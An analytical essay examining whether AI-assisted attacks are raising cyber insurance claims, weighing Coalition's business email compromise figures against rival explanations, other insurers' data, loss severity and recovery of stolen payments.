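On 24 November 2026, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were using automated tools, originally designed for testing a company's defenses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the attacks or weaknesses was new, but the officials said attackers could now work faster and more persistently, at low cost.

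The finding concerns break-ins through systems a company exposes to the internet, such as websites and servers, so it is only indirect evidence about email fraud. It does show criminals adopting AI for the kind of reason the cost argument predicts. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's assessment that, compared with human attackers who lack them, AI tools work faster, search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures and are cheap to run at scale, but offer no capability that a typical attacker could not already get.

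Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described a similar pattern at a conference in November. He said the firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave only basic instructions, and the agent found a way in and used it within 90 minutes. Loui said that many groups got by with cheap, older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

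Insurers have reason to worry even if criminals are only doing what they have always done, because the condition p × T > c does not depend on novelty. An old trick whose cost falls from $200 to $5 can become profitable without changing in any other way, while a clever new one that costs $50,000 per attempt might never threaten a dental practice. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made much the same point when he said that the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organizations had previously tolerated. According to the agency's annual review, in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

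Because these attacks aren't new, existing defenses still help. The NCSC says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the automated attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. In email fraud, calling the supplier to check a request works just as well when a machine wrote it. Businesses that already take such precautions may lose little when attacks get cheaper. The most exposed are those that went without precautions for years and escaped harm because nobody found them worth attacking.

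## Second premise: AI is already raising the number of claims

Coalition's evidence that AI is already raising the number of claims is a 30% rise in BEC claims frequency in late 2025. Overall claims frequency was roughly stable from 2022 through 2025. Woods adds that there is "growing evidence" that AI-enabled automation is contributing to the increase in BEC.

The statement about overall stability is accurate, at least for the later years. Coalition's overall claims frequency fell 7% in 2024 (Risk & Insurance, *Active Cyber Risk Management Drives 7% Decrease in Claims Frequency*, 2025) and rose 3% in 2025 (Insurance Times, *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware*, 2026), leaving it about 4% below its 2023 level.

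### What the 30% rise measures

Woods links the 30% to Coalition's AI briefing but doesn't say which months count as late 2025, or whether Coalition compared them with the same months of 2024 or with earlier months of 2025. The annual figures narrow this down a little. Help Net Security reports that BEC frequency rose 15% in 2025, to 0.47%. If frequency was the same as in 2024 for the first half of the year and 30% higher for the second half, the rise for the year would be exactly 15%. Other readings also fit, as long as some of the rise came in the earlier months.

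| Months that count as "late 2025" | Compared with | Change from 2024 in the rest of 2025 that gives 15% for the year |
|---|---|---|
| July to December | July to December 2024 | None |
| July to December | January to June 2025 | None |
| October to December | October to December 2024 | Up 10% |
| October to December | January to September 2025 | Up 7% |

(The table assumes that frequency was level throughout 2024 and that Coalition had about the same number of policies all year.)

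All four versions are plausible, so the 30% and 15% figures are consistent. But both come from the same insurer and largely from the same claims, so neither can confirm the other. Neither figure shows why claims rose.

A 30% rise in BEC frequency would raise Coalition's overall claims frequency by about 8% if nothing else changed. BEC frequency increased 15% to 0.47%, which implies a frequency of about 0.41% in 2024. Adding 30% to the 2024 figure gives 0.53%, or about 12 more claims a year for every 10,000 policies.

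Woods's statement that the upward trend continued into 2026 is also hard to interpret without numbers. If BEC frequency stayed at 0.53% throughout 2026, the annual figure would still be 13% higher than in 2025, because frequency was lower in the first part of 2025. Coalition's next annual report would have to show a rise clearly above 13% to establish that BEC kept getting more frequent after the end of 2025.

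Chance could explain part of the annual rise. If Coalition had 100,000 policies in each year, it would have received about 409 BEC claims in 2024 and 470 in 2025. Chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about 30, and these differ by 61, roughly twice as much. That would be fairly unusual but not extraordinary, particularly for a company that tracks several kinds of claims and naturally talks about the one that changed. A further rise in 2026 makes chance a much less likely explanation.

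### Fewer claims for stolen payments

The same data count against the financial fraud half of the warning that Underhill reported. FTF claims frequency fell 18% in 2025, to 0.42%. By the same rough test, that fall is about three times the normal scatter, so there is stronger statistical evidence for it than for the rise in BEC.

The table below works out the 2024 figures from the 2025 figures and the reported changes.

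| Type of claim | 2024 frequency (calculated) | 2025 frequency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | 0.41% | 0.47% | +15% |
| FTF | 0.51% | 0.42% | −18% |
| BEC and FTF together | 0.92% | 0.89% | −3% |
| All other claims | 0.57% | 0.65% | +13% |
| All claims | 1.50% | 1.54% | +3% |

The combined frequency of BEC and FTF claims fell 3% in 2025, though rounding makes that fall uncertain. Calculating from their share of all claims, which was 60% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, gives a flat result instead. The rise in Coalition's overall claim frequency in 2025 therefore came mostly from other types of claims. Ransomware was probably not the cause either, because Business Insurance reports that its frequency was unchanged at 0.32%.

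If Coalition counted the same way in both years, mailbox break-ins that led to a claim rose from about 0.58% of policies in 2024 to 0.69% in 2025, an increase of nearly a fifth. The share of break-ins ending in a stolen payment was about 30% in both years. These figures suggest that break-ins became more common among Coalition's customers, or at least that more of them led to claims. They make it less likely that, as suggested earlier, attackers broke into no more mailboxes than before but stole money through fewer of them, which would have moved claims from FTF to BEC.

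On the same assumption, the fall in FTF came entirely from thefts without a confirmed break-in, which dropped by roughly 40%. This group includes fake invoices from lookalike addresses and emails impersonating the boss. A large decline here is surprising if AI was making fraud easier in 2025, because these crimes depend most on convincing text. Perhaps accounts departments got better at checking payment requests. Criminals may also have switched from impersonating people to breaking into their mailboxes, in which case part of the rise in BEC would reflect a change of method rather than additional crime.

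The warning about financial fraud could still be right for two reasons. Coalition's annual report covers claims only up to December 2025, so FTF may have started rising in 2026. About half of FTF events also begin with a mailbox break-in, so more break-ins could lead to more thefts later. A published FTF frequency for 2026 would settle whether FTF rose that year and help show whether break-ins are leading to more thefts. Until one is published, the claims data support a warning about break-ins much better than one about stolen payments.

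### Rising together and causing the rise

BEC claims rose while AI tools spread among criminals. We would expect this if AI caused the rise, but many other things also changed in late 2025.

To tell how many extra claims AI caused, an insurer has to estimate how many there would have been without it. A count of attacks involving AI doesn't provide that estimate. Suppose that an insurer expected 100 BEC claims and received 130, and that investigators found signs of AI in 65 of them. AI might have caused fewer than 30 extra claims, because many of the 65 criminals might have succeeded with the methods they had used the year before. It could also have caused more than 30, if better defenses prevented some claims that would otherwise have occurred.

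Some widely repeated statistics blur this distinction. Huntress measured 1,380% growth in a login technique that gets around passwords, which criminals can use with or without AI. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026), relaying a TechRadar story about that research, attributes the growth largely to AI. Allianz's report on AI losses, as Hinton describes it, cites a CrowdStrike finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89%. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using a chatbot, the count of such attacks could rise by 100 even if the gang attacks no more often than before.

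In a blog post of 6 November 2026, Coalition also said that its researchers had found thousands of AI hacking harnesses exposed on the open internet. These programs let an AI model operate hacking tools. The discovery supports the view that many attackers now use AI, but it came about a year after BEC claims started to rise, and it does not connect any of the harnesses to an insurance claim.

### Four rival explanations

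Criminals can rent phishing kits that get around the extra login checks many companies use, and such a kit would produce more mailbox break-ins even if it contained no AI. The technique behind EvilTokens is unlikely to explain many of the break-ins in late 2025. If its use rose 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and early 2026, it was only about one-fifteenth as common in late 2025 as it later became. But older kits that used other methods could have contributed.

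EvilTokens might well have contributed to BEC claims in 2026. For BEC frequency to stay 0.12 percentage points above its 2024 level, Coalition's 110,000 policyholders would have to make about 80 extra claims over the seven months EvilTokens operated. That is less than 1% of the more than 10,000 organizations the service's customers got into. But even a complete list of victims would not show how many claims were due to AI.

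*Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft took down EvilTokens in September with a court's authorization. The takedown allows a rough test of EvilTokens' effect on claims. If BEC claims fall in the following months, EvilTokens was probably responsible for a good part of the increase. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because its customers may have moved to a competitor and Britain's cybersecurity agency saw other kinds of AI-assisted attacks rise from about the same time.

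A change in the mix of policyholders can raise claims frequency even if no business has become more likely to suffer an attack. Suppose 90% of an insurer's policies are with firms whose BEC frequency is 0.4%, and 10% are with firms at 1.0%. The average is 0.46%. If the riskier group grows to 20% of the policies, the average rises to 0.52%, an increase of 13%.

Growth in the number of policyholders probably can't explain a 30% rise in BEC frequency at Coalition by itself. Coalition's 2026 annual report drew on more than 100,000 policyholders, and its AI briefing drew on more than 110,000. If the first 100,000 kept a BEC frequency of 0.41%, the additional 10,000 would need a frequency of about 1.75% to bring the average up to 0.53%. It seems unlikely that new policyholders would have more than four times the frequency of the others. However, the two totals are only lower bounds, and they don't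 show how many customers left and were replaced.

The rise was also very uneven between countries. Canadian Underwriter reports a 171% increase in BEC in 2025. The figure appears to refer to Canada, since Coalition's increase across all five of its countries was 15%. If, hypothetically, Canadian businesses made up 5% of Coalition's policyholders and started from an average frequency, a 171% rise there would add almost 9 percentage points to the worldwide figure, more than half of the total increase. Criminals can use the same AI models against companies in Toronto and Chicago, so such a large difference suggests either a local cause or Canadian numbers small enough to fluctuate widely.

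Businesses may have started noticing break-ins that they would previously have missed. If a criminal reads a mailbox for two weeks, finds nothing useful and leaves, the business can file a claim only if somebody spots him. Help Net Security attributes smaller average BEC losses in 2025 to faster detection and response, and the same improvement could increase the number of incidents that businesses find. It should also let them stop more intruders before any money moves, which would lower the share of break-ins that end in theft. That share was about 30% in both years, which is evidence against detection as the main explanation, but not very strong evidence because the two figures come from different reports.

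Coalition's claims frequency could rise without any additional crime if the company persuaded some customers to report problems sooner. Coalition writes in a post on its website that many businesses hesitate to report because they want to investigate on their own and avoid a claim. According to Risk & Insurance, 64% of the claims that Coalition closed in 2025 cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) said the company had handled 56% of reported matters in 2024 at no added cost to policyholders, though the two measures may differ slightly. Customers who learn that reporting is usually free will probably report more.

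Coalition could test most of these explanations with data that it either has or could collect.

| Explanation | What the claims data should show |
|---|---|
| AI automation | More intruders who search mailboxes at machine speed, and a larger rise among criminals who adopted AI than among those who did not |
| New phishing kits without AI | Extra claims concentrated in a few login techniques, with a similar rise for kits that contain no AI |
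| Different policyholders | Little or no rise among businesses that Coalition insured in both years |
| Better detection | Less time between the break-in and its discovery, and a smaller share of break-ins ending in theft |
| More reporting | More small claims, but no rise in the break-ins that Coalition's own monitoring finds |

Coalition can run the test for reporting because it can see intrusions at customers of its detection service whether or not anyone files a claim. Comparing businesses insured in both years would be easiest, since it needs only a policy number and a date for each claim. Separating AI from ordinary software would be hardest.

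More than one of these explanations could be true. If half of the 30% came from new kits and better reporting, AI could still have raised BEC frequency by 15%. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to an effect larger than the whole observed rise. AI is well suited to searching mailboxes, so an effect of zero seems unlikely by 2026, but it's quite possible for the second half of 2025.

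### What other insurers and the authorities have counted

Coalition's customers are not typical of insured businesses. In its report on 2024, the company said that they made 73% fewer claims than the industry average, so it is worth checking whether others saw a similar rise.

The nearest match comes from Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers Europe and the UK. Claims frequency reached a five-year low among Chubb's midsize and large customers but rose sharply among small and medium-sized firms. This pattern fits the argument that cheaper attacks make small businesses worth attacking. Chubb links AI to a faster and wider spread of risk, although it also credits AI with helping companies find weaknesses before an attack. These frequencies cover all cyber claims, including ransomware, so the increase at small firms may have little to do with email. The increase is also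 hard to reconcile with Coalition's data, which show a stable overall frequency among mostly small customers. The difference could come from the countries covered, the size of the firms or how each insurer counts a claim.

*Business email compromise dominates SME cyber claims* (Richardson, 2026) reports that BEC dominates claims from small and midsize businesses in Australia, based on 2026 data from the insurer Emergence. This supports Coalition on the importance of BEC to small firms but can't confirm that BEC is increasing, because its share of claims would also grow if ransomware claims fell. Emergence may also define BEC more broadly than Coalition does.

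Insurance Business' *Business email fraud drives bulk of US cybercrime losses* (2026) describes an analysis of FBI data which found that BEC caused more than seven times the combined losses from ransomware, data breaches and intellectual property theft in 2025. The FBI defines BEC differently, so this ratio is very weak evidence about mailbox break-ins. It also measures money lost in a single year, so it doesn't show whether AI has raised the number of claims. BEC could have caused most of the losses for a decade, starting long before criminals had useful AI models.

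The FBI's figures for crimes involving AI are no better a test of the premise. Hinton gives a total of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025. That sum covers all kinds of online crime, including investment scams that target private savers and would never lead to a claim on a business's cyber policy.

*Why AI scams make people the last line of defence* (Cueto, 2026) reports Australian scam losses of A$554.1 million in six months, while the number of scam reports fell 11%. These are not insurance claims, and victims may have reported less often. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that more capable AI has already increased every kind of fraud.

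The ratings agency AM Best found that cyber claims rose by 40% across the American insurance market, according to Security Magazine. This figure can't be compared directly with Coalition's much smaller increase, because it counts total claims rather than claims per policy. If the number of policies had also grown by 40%, claims frequency would not have changed. The figure also combines every kind of cyber claim, so it doesn't show whether email fraud caused the increase.

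Cybercrime appears to be a growing problem for small businesses in Europe, and email crime is a large part of it in several countries. None of these sources independently confirms a 30% rise in mailbox break-ins or isolates the effect of AI.

### AI losses under other labels

Allianz found that insurers record many losses involving AI under other labels, which makes it hard to tell from their files whether the number of such claims is growing. According to Hinton's account of the report, this happens partly because an employee may have used an AI tool without permission, or nobody may have documented its use. The categories also overlap, so an insurer could reasonably file a case in which facial recognition software violates someone's privacy as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

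Given Allianz's finding, the small number of claims labeled AI doesn't show that AI has had little effect on email fraud. But the finding doesn't support Coalition's warning either. Allianz is also Coalition's business partner, so it is a less independent source than another insurer would be.

Allianz is developing a system to track AI claims by what caused the loss. One of its four categories, "AI-accelerated loss", covers cases in which AI increases the scale of harmful activity, such as deepfake fraud and automated attacks. Coalition's warning fits this category, though the category would be difficult to apply to a mailbox break-in.

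Other insurers doubt that a separate count would make much sense. Chubb's *Risk Management* page describes AI as a multiplier of existing risks, including cyber and crime, rather than a source of entirely new categories of claims. In *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026), the head of cyber at the insurer HSB argues for keeping AI-powered attacks within ordinary cyber cover. That may be a sensible way to decide what a policy should cover, but it means insurers could keep paying for AI-enabled fraud for years without learning how much of it they are covering.

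### The delay between attack and claim

Claims can also be missing because they haven't arrived yet. Coalition made this argument about a different kind of attack in the autumn of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, describes two critical flaws in PHP that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. Its developers released fixes on 21 October, four days after Amazon first saw attempts to exploit the flaws. Attackers soon made millions of attempts, but insurers had received few claims by early November.

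Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, gave several reasons for the delay. Crashing a vulnerable server takes an afternoon, he wrote, but taking control of one can take weeks or months. The main obstacle is a defense that puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in the computer's memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to find them. An attack that works on one version of PHP often fails on another, and most of the vulnerable servers Coalition found were running old versions at dozens of different update levels. Even after a successful break-in, Henriques wrote, the claim always comes weeks later, with the ransom note or the stolen data.

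The delay could be shorter than he expects. OffSec, a security training company, says researchers have already built attacks that get past the memory defense, and that a team at the security company Wiz used AI to do in a week what had once taken top experts months. The flaws can also leak passwords from a server's memory, and a criminal with a password doesn't need to take control of the server. But AM Best expects some attackers to wait, which would spread the claims over a longer period.

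Email fraud has a similar delay, since a business may not discover a break-in until the attacker sends a false invoice months later. BEC claims from late 2025 therefore reflect break-ins from then or somewhat earlier. The AI tools that could have contributed are the ones criminals were using in mid-2025, which were much less capable than those they have now. Claims from the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 likewise might not show up fully until 2027.

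This argument can fit any outcome, because a rise in claims can be blamed on AI and an absence of claims can be put down to a delay. Henriques's estimate of "weeks" at least sets an approximate deadline. By the end of January 2027, more than 14 weeks will have passed since the fixes came out. If few claims have arrived by the spring, a delay will no longer be a good explanation, even allowing for patient attackers.

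In November, Coalition's own Australian general manager said that a surge in software weaknesses found with AI had not led to the claims the market expected (Wood, 2026, *Cyber insurance claims have not followed AI vulnerability spike*). The article was published the day after Underhill's report of the warning. The two are consistent, because software weaknesses and mailbox break-ins lead to different kinds of claims. But we can't reliably infer that claims will rise because AI has made one step of an attack easier. AI speeds up an early step in both cases, but more claims have followed only for BEC so far.

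### Coalition's commercial interest

Coalition earns money when businesses worry about cyberattacks. It advertises on its website that its current policy explicitly covers AI-related security events, including deepfake fraud. A warning that AI is increasing claims is good marketing for that cover and for the company's security services, and it also prepares customers for any rise in premiums.

However, both Woods and the Australian general manager acknowledged that AI had not driven up every kind of claim. A company interested only in frightening its customers would probably not have said so, which makes Coalition's statement about BEC more credible. The incentive remains, because a security company can also win trust by sounding measured.

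Coalition has an interest in the other direction too. It tells customers that its "Active Insurance" prevents attacks, so a rise in BEC among its own policyholders is slightly embarrassing. That makes the rise more believable, but it's also a reason to be careful about the explanation, because AI is a convenient cause for an insurer that promises to keep its customers safe. Coalition credited active risk management when its claims frequency fell in 2024, and pointed to criminals' use of AI when the frequency of one type of claim rose in late 2025. Both explanations may be correct, but Coalition chose the one that suited it each time, and it has published much better evidence for the changes in frequency than for their causes.

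## Third premise: more claims mean larger losses for insurers

BEC is Coalition's most common type of claim, but the average BEC claim costs only about a tenth as much as the average ransomware claim. The effect of more BEC on an insurer's losses therefore depends heavily on what attackers do after they break in. The table below multiplies each claim type's 2025 frequency by its average loss, using figures Help Net Security reported.

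| Type of claim | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per policy | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | 0.47% | $27,000 | $127 | 7% |
| FTF | 0.42% | $141,000 | $592 | 33% |
| Ransomware | 0.32% | $262,000 | $838 | 47% |
| All other claims | 0.33% | about $69,000 | $229 | 13% |
| All claims | 1.54% | $116,000 | $1,786 | 100% |

(The row for other claims is what remains after subtracting the three main types from the total, so it is less precise than the rest.)

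Coalition (2026) put the average ransomware loss at $269,000 in its announcement of the results. Using that figure would add $22 to the expected loss from ransomware, which is too little to affect the argument.

BEC made up 31% of claims but only 7% of losses. A mailbox break-in that goes no further leads mainly to professional fees, whereas ransomware can stop a business from operating and FTF takes its money directly.

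### What a 30% rise would cost

The table shows the added cost of a 30% rise in BEC claims from their 2025 level in three cases: nothing else changes, the thefts that begin with BEC also rise 30%, or all FTF and ransomware claims also rise 30%.

| What rises by 30% | Added expected loss per policy | Increase in total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| BEC only | $38 | 2.1% |
| BEC, and FTF that begins with BEC | $112 | 6.2% |
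| BEC, all FTF and ransomware | $467 | 26% |

The $38 is 30% of $127. For the second row, 52% of FTF events began with BEC, and these had an average loss of $112,000. They therefore cost 0.42% × 52% × $112,000 = $245 per policy, and 30% of that is $73. The third row is 30% of the combined expected loss from the three main types.

A 2.1% increase would be hard to notice because it is within the normal year-to-year variation for an insurer with 100,000 policies. The table's 30% assumption is also harsher than the rise Woods reported, because the 2025 average already includes part of that rise. If BEC frequency settled at the 0.53% calculated earlier, that would add about $17 per policy, or 1%, to the 2025 figure.

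The warning about losses therefore depends on whether email compromise leads to theft or ransomware. A 30% rise in BEC means about 14 more claims a year for every 10,000 policies, which would cost about $380,000 at $27,000 each. One more average ransomware attack among those 10,000 businesses would add $262,000.

In both 2024 and 2025, about 30% of the break-ins that led to a claim ended in a stolen payment. The second row assumes that this share stays the same, but it could rise. Coalition's *Bank Impersonation* describes a scam that became much more common among its policyholders in early 2026. A caller claims to be from the fraud department of the company's bank, warns an employee of a suspicious transfer, and asks for a password or login code to "stop" it, then uses these to take money from the account. The caller almost always names the right bank, and Coalition says that this information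 most often comes from a compromised mailbox. Thefts in which the criminal deals with the bank directly are also expensive. In 2025, false instructions sent straight to banks led to an average loss of $218,000, compared with $127,000 for FTF through social engineering.

The link between email compromise and ransomware is much weaker. In 2025, 38% of ransomware attacks on Coalition's customers began with software flaws and 27% with compromised login details, the two most common causes. Only some of those logins would have come from email attacks. Even if ransomware attacks using stolen login details of any origin also became 30% more common, they would add about $68 per policy. The total increase, including the added BEC and the thefts that follow from it, would be $179, or 10%. This is a fairly generous estimate of the effect of a 30% rise in email compromise alone.

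A 26% increase would also require AI to help criminals who don't use email at all. In *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that AI is not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime. They say criminals typically innovate because an existing source of income has closed, and less often because a new technology has become available. This is a reason not to expect more ransomware merely because better AI exists. However, 86% of ransomware victims insured by Coalition refused to pay in 2025, which puts pressure on ransomware gangs' income and, by the same theory, gives them a motive to change their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency has also reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks on internet-facing systems, through which ransomware gangs often get in. That rise began after the article came out. A 26% increase is possible,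 but most of it would not come from email fraud.

### Expected losses fell in 2025

The main objection to the premise is that losses fell in the last full year before the warning, even though claims became more frequent. Overall frequency rose 3% but the average loss fell 19%, so the expected loss per policy fell by about 17% (1.03 × 0.81 ≈ 0.83).

| Type of claim | Change in frequency | Change in average loss | Change in expected loss |
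|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | +15% | −28% | −17% |
| FTF | −18% | −14% | −29% |
| Ransomware | Flat | −19% | −19% |
| All claims | +3% | −19% | −17% |

Coalition sees the clearest effect of AI in BEC claims, which became more common even as their expected cost per policy fell. If frequency rises 30%, a 23% drop in the average loss keeps the expected loss unchanged, and the average BEC loss fell by more than that in 2025.

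More reporting of minor break-ins could explain only part of this fall. Even if the extra 15% of BEC claims had cost nothing, the average would have fallen by only 13%, so the other claims must have become at least 17% cheaper on average.

The 19% fall in the overall average is less certain, because Coalition has revised the figure for 2024. Jones (2025) originally reported an average loss of $115,000 for that year in *Insights from Coalition's 2025 Cyber Claims Report*. A fall of 19% to $116,000 implies that the 2024 average is now about $143,000, roughly a quarter higher. Such revisions are normal in insurance. A lawsuit over a data breach can take years, so the cost of a claim often isn't known when the insurer first publishes an average.

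Coalition says its data run to 31 December 2025, and it published the results on 5 March 2026, when the newest claims were only about two months old. If the 2025 average also grows by a quarter, it will reach about $144,000, erasing the entire fall. Coalition may have already allowed for this by estimating the final cost of open claims, in which case the average should change less.

The 2024 figures also seem to mix different measures. If we weight the original averages for BEC, FTF and ransomware by their shares of claims, the overall average would be about $130,000 even if every other claim had cost nothing, but Coalition published an average of $115,000. Jones calls the FTF figure "initial" severity, which may mean the loss before any stolen money was recovered, while the overall average might be the loss after recovery. Some of the later revision could therefore come from a change of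 method.

| Type of claim | 2024 average, as first published | 2024 average, implied by the 2026 report | 2025 average, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | $35,000 | $37,500 | $27,000 |
| FTF | $185,000 | $164,000 | $141,000 |
| Ransomware | $292,000 | $323,000 | $262,000 |
| All claims | $115,000 | $143,000 | $116,000 |

For each of the three main types, the average fell in 2025 whichever 2024 figure is used. The falls range from 10% for ransomware to 28% for BEC. The objection is therefore well supported for email crime, the subject of the warning. It is weaker for claims as a whole, because the overall average was flat between the two figures Coalition first published.

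### Small firms and large firms

Chubb publishes frequency and severity by size of company, so it is possible to check whether another insurer saw the same pattern.

| Chubb's customers, by annual revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 and 2025 | Average claim, 2024 and 2025 | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, under $100 million | 1.21, then 1.39 | $215,000, then $142,000 | −24% |
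| US, $100 million to $1 billion | 6.02, then 5.22 | $619,000, then $759,000 | +6% |
| US, $1 billion or more | 15.16, then 9.95 | $2.2 million, then $4.4 million | +31% |
| Europe and UK, up to $10 million | 0.85, then 1.58 | $51,000, then $83,000 | About +200% |

Like Coalition's customers, Chubb's small American customers had more claims, but the claims were much cheaper. Larger American companies had fewer but more expensive claims. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the average claim from the largest of these companies was 586% higher than in 2021.

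Chubb blames the increase among larger companies mainly on business interruption and on lawsuits over data breaches and privacy, rather than on email fraud. *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (Coker, 2026) also points to privacy litigation. In one case that Chubb describes, which involved no criminal, law firms sent a midsize company thousands of demands because its website used tracking software, and the company settled for about $6.5 million. Such costs can raise an insurer's losses in the same years that attackers adopt AI, so a rise in total cyber losses would be poor evidence for Coalition's warning.

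Small firms in Europe and the UK are a more troubling exception, because both frequency and severity rose. Their expected loss roughly tripled, from about $430 to $1,310 per policy. These firms are similar in size to many of Coalition's customers, and they show that severity doesn't always fall enough to offset more claims. Some of the increase could be a return to normal after an unusually good year, since frequency had fallen from 1.04 claims per 100 policies in 2023 to 0.85 in 2024. The figures also cover more than email fraud.

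Coalition's average covers a similar range. Risk & Insurance reports that Coalition customers with more than $100 million in revenue had a claims frequency of 5.72% and an average loss of $268,000, which implies an expected loss of about $15,300 per policy. Customers with less than $25 million in revenue had a claims frequency of 1.21% and an average loss of $77,000, which implies about $930 per policy. The $1,786 average is almost twice the expected loss for these smaller customers. The average loss fell by 7% for the larger companies and 15% for the smaller ones.

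### What makes claims cheaper

Help Net Security attributes the fall in BEC losses to faster detection, which is plausible given what companies have to pay for after a break-in. When the average BEC loss rose 23% in 2024, Jones put part of the increase down to higher prices for lawyers, investigators, notices and "data mining", which here means searching the stolen messages for personal information. An intruder removed within an hour has usually seen less than one who stays for a month, so there is less to search and fewer people to notify. According to *How AI Is rewriting the anatomy of cyber loss*, an article from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, the cyber insurer Resilience also thinks that outcomes increasingly depend on how fast a business detects and contains an attack. Both insurers are offering explanations for their own results, though, and average losses grouped by the time it took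 to discover the intruder would be much better evidence.

Stronger logins work earlier and mainly reduce the number of claims. With an ordinary extra login check, the employee types a code, which a criminal can obtain through a fake page or a phone call. A phishing-resistant login uses a passkey or physical key that works only with the genuine website, so the employee has no code to give away. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite a finding that ordinary multifactor login could have prevented four of the six largest data breaches of 2024. That finding supports extra login checks in general, but it concerns huge data thefts and doesn't show how much a phishing-resistant login would save a small firm on email fraud. Such a login also wouldn't have stopped EvilTokens, whose victims signed in on a real Microsoft page and unknowingly approved the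 attacker's device. A company has to block or restrict this way of signing in to prevent that.

Checking a change of bank details by phone can prevent the theft even after the attacker has read every message in the mailbox. Chubb describes a new employee who changed a longtime supplier's bank details after receiving an email that appeared to come from the supplier. The employee didn't call the supplier's office, which would probably have prevented the claim. The company lost more than $100,000 and recovered nothing from the bank or the supplier, and Chubb reimbursed it.

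The call must go to a number the company already had. If the fraudsters supplied the contact, as in the $190,000 deepfake case, they can confirm their own story.

Some survey evidence suggests that businesses stop most payment fraud attempts. *Payment Fraud Controls Have To Work When Nobody Notices Anything Wrong* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 750 American finance and accounting staff by Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software. Of those whose organizations had faced a known attempt in the past two years, 72% said it was caught before any money moved. Half of all respondents said they had approved, or nearly approved, an unusual request because it seemed to come from someone they trusted.

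These answers imply that about 15% of the organizations lost money to payment fraud in two years (28% of the 54% that knew of an attempt), or about 7.5% a year. That is about 18 times Coalition's FTF frequency. The respondents may work for larger companies than Coalition insures, and many losses may have been too small for an insurance claim. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the 72% who lost no money are a poor guide to what happens at insured businesses. The survey also can't show which precautions worked.

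Tested backups have probably saved the most money on ransomware. They let a business restore its systems without paying, and 86% of Coalition policyholders hit by ransomware refused to pay in 2025. Jones says 44% paid in 2024, but he describes those payments as "deemed reasonable and necessary", so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the 14% who paid in 2025. The average payment in 2025 was $355,000. If 44% of victims had paid that amount instead of 14%, the average ransomware loss would have been about $106,000 higher, before subtracting what the others spent restoring their systems. This is more than the fall in the average ransomware loss that year.

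Shelley Ma, who leads incident response at a Coalition affiliate, told Help Net Security that businesses should isolate backups from the main network, protect them with separate login details and practice a full restoration. But backups can't undo data theft. Coalition's claims averaged $138,000 when attackers only locked systems and $299,000 when they also stole data. About 85% of its ransomware claims in 2025 involved data theft. Resilience found that attacks involving only data theft made up 57% of all attacks in 2025, as criminals tried to get around better backups. Backups may therefore be close to the limit of what they can save.

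### Recovering stolen money

Quick reporting gives an insurer a chance to recover stolen money through banks and law enforcement, which is called a clawback. In 2025 Coalition recovered $21.8 million for policyholders. It got at least some money back in 32% of reported funds transfer fraud (FTF) events, and the average recovery was $202,000.

These figures imply about 108 successful recoveries, worth an average of about $65,000 across all FTF events (32% × $202,000), or $271 per Coalition policy in force. That is seven times the $38 that a 30% rise in BEC would add. The average successful recovery, $202,000, was larger than the average FTF loss of $141,000, either because Coalition recovers money mostly from the largest thefts or because the $141,000 was calculated after subtracting recoveries.

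Fast reporting matters because criminals quickly move the money to other accounts. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, says it is most likely to stop or recover a fraudulent wire transfer reported to law enforcement within 72 hours. Coalition calls these three days the "Golden Window", and some of its policyholders bear less of the loss if they report within it. In an older account, Coalition said it had recovered money up to two weeks after a transfer but that its chances were much better within two days. In another guide, Coalition also stresses the first 48 hours but says it has sometimes recovered money months later.

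The comparison between early and late reports doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a business that notices a theft on the same day may also have better records and a more helpful bank. But speed almost certainly makes a difference of its own, since a bank can only freeze money that is still in an account it can reach.

Recoveries were smaller in 2025 than in 2024, when Coalition recovered $31 million. According to Jones, policyholders in 2024 got all their money back in 12% of reported FTF events and some of it in another 24%. The share of events with any recovery fell from 36% to 32% in 2025, and the average recovery fell from $278,000 to $202,000. Most of the decline in the total probably came from smaller thefts. Jones had already noticed fewer attempts to steal very large sums in 2024, possibly because banks were flagging and holding large transfers.

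### Whether these savings would survive faster attacks

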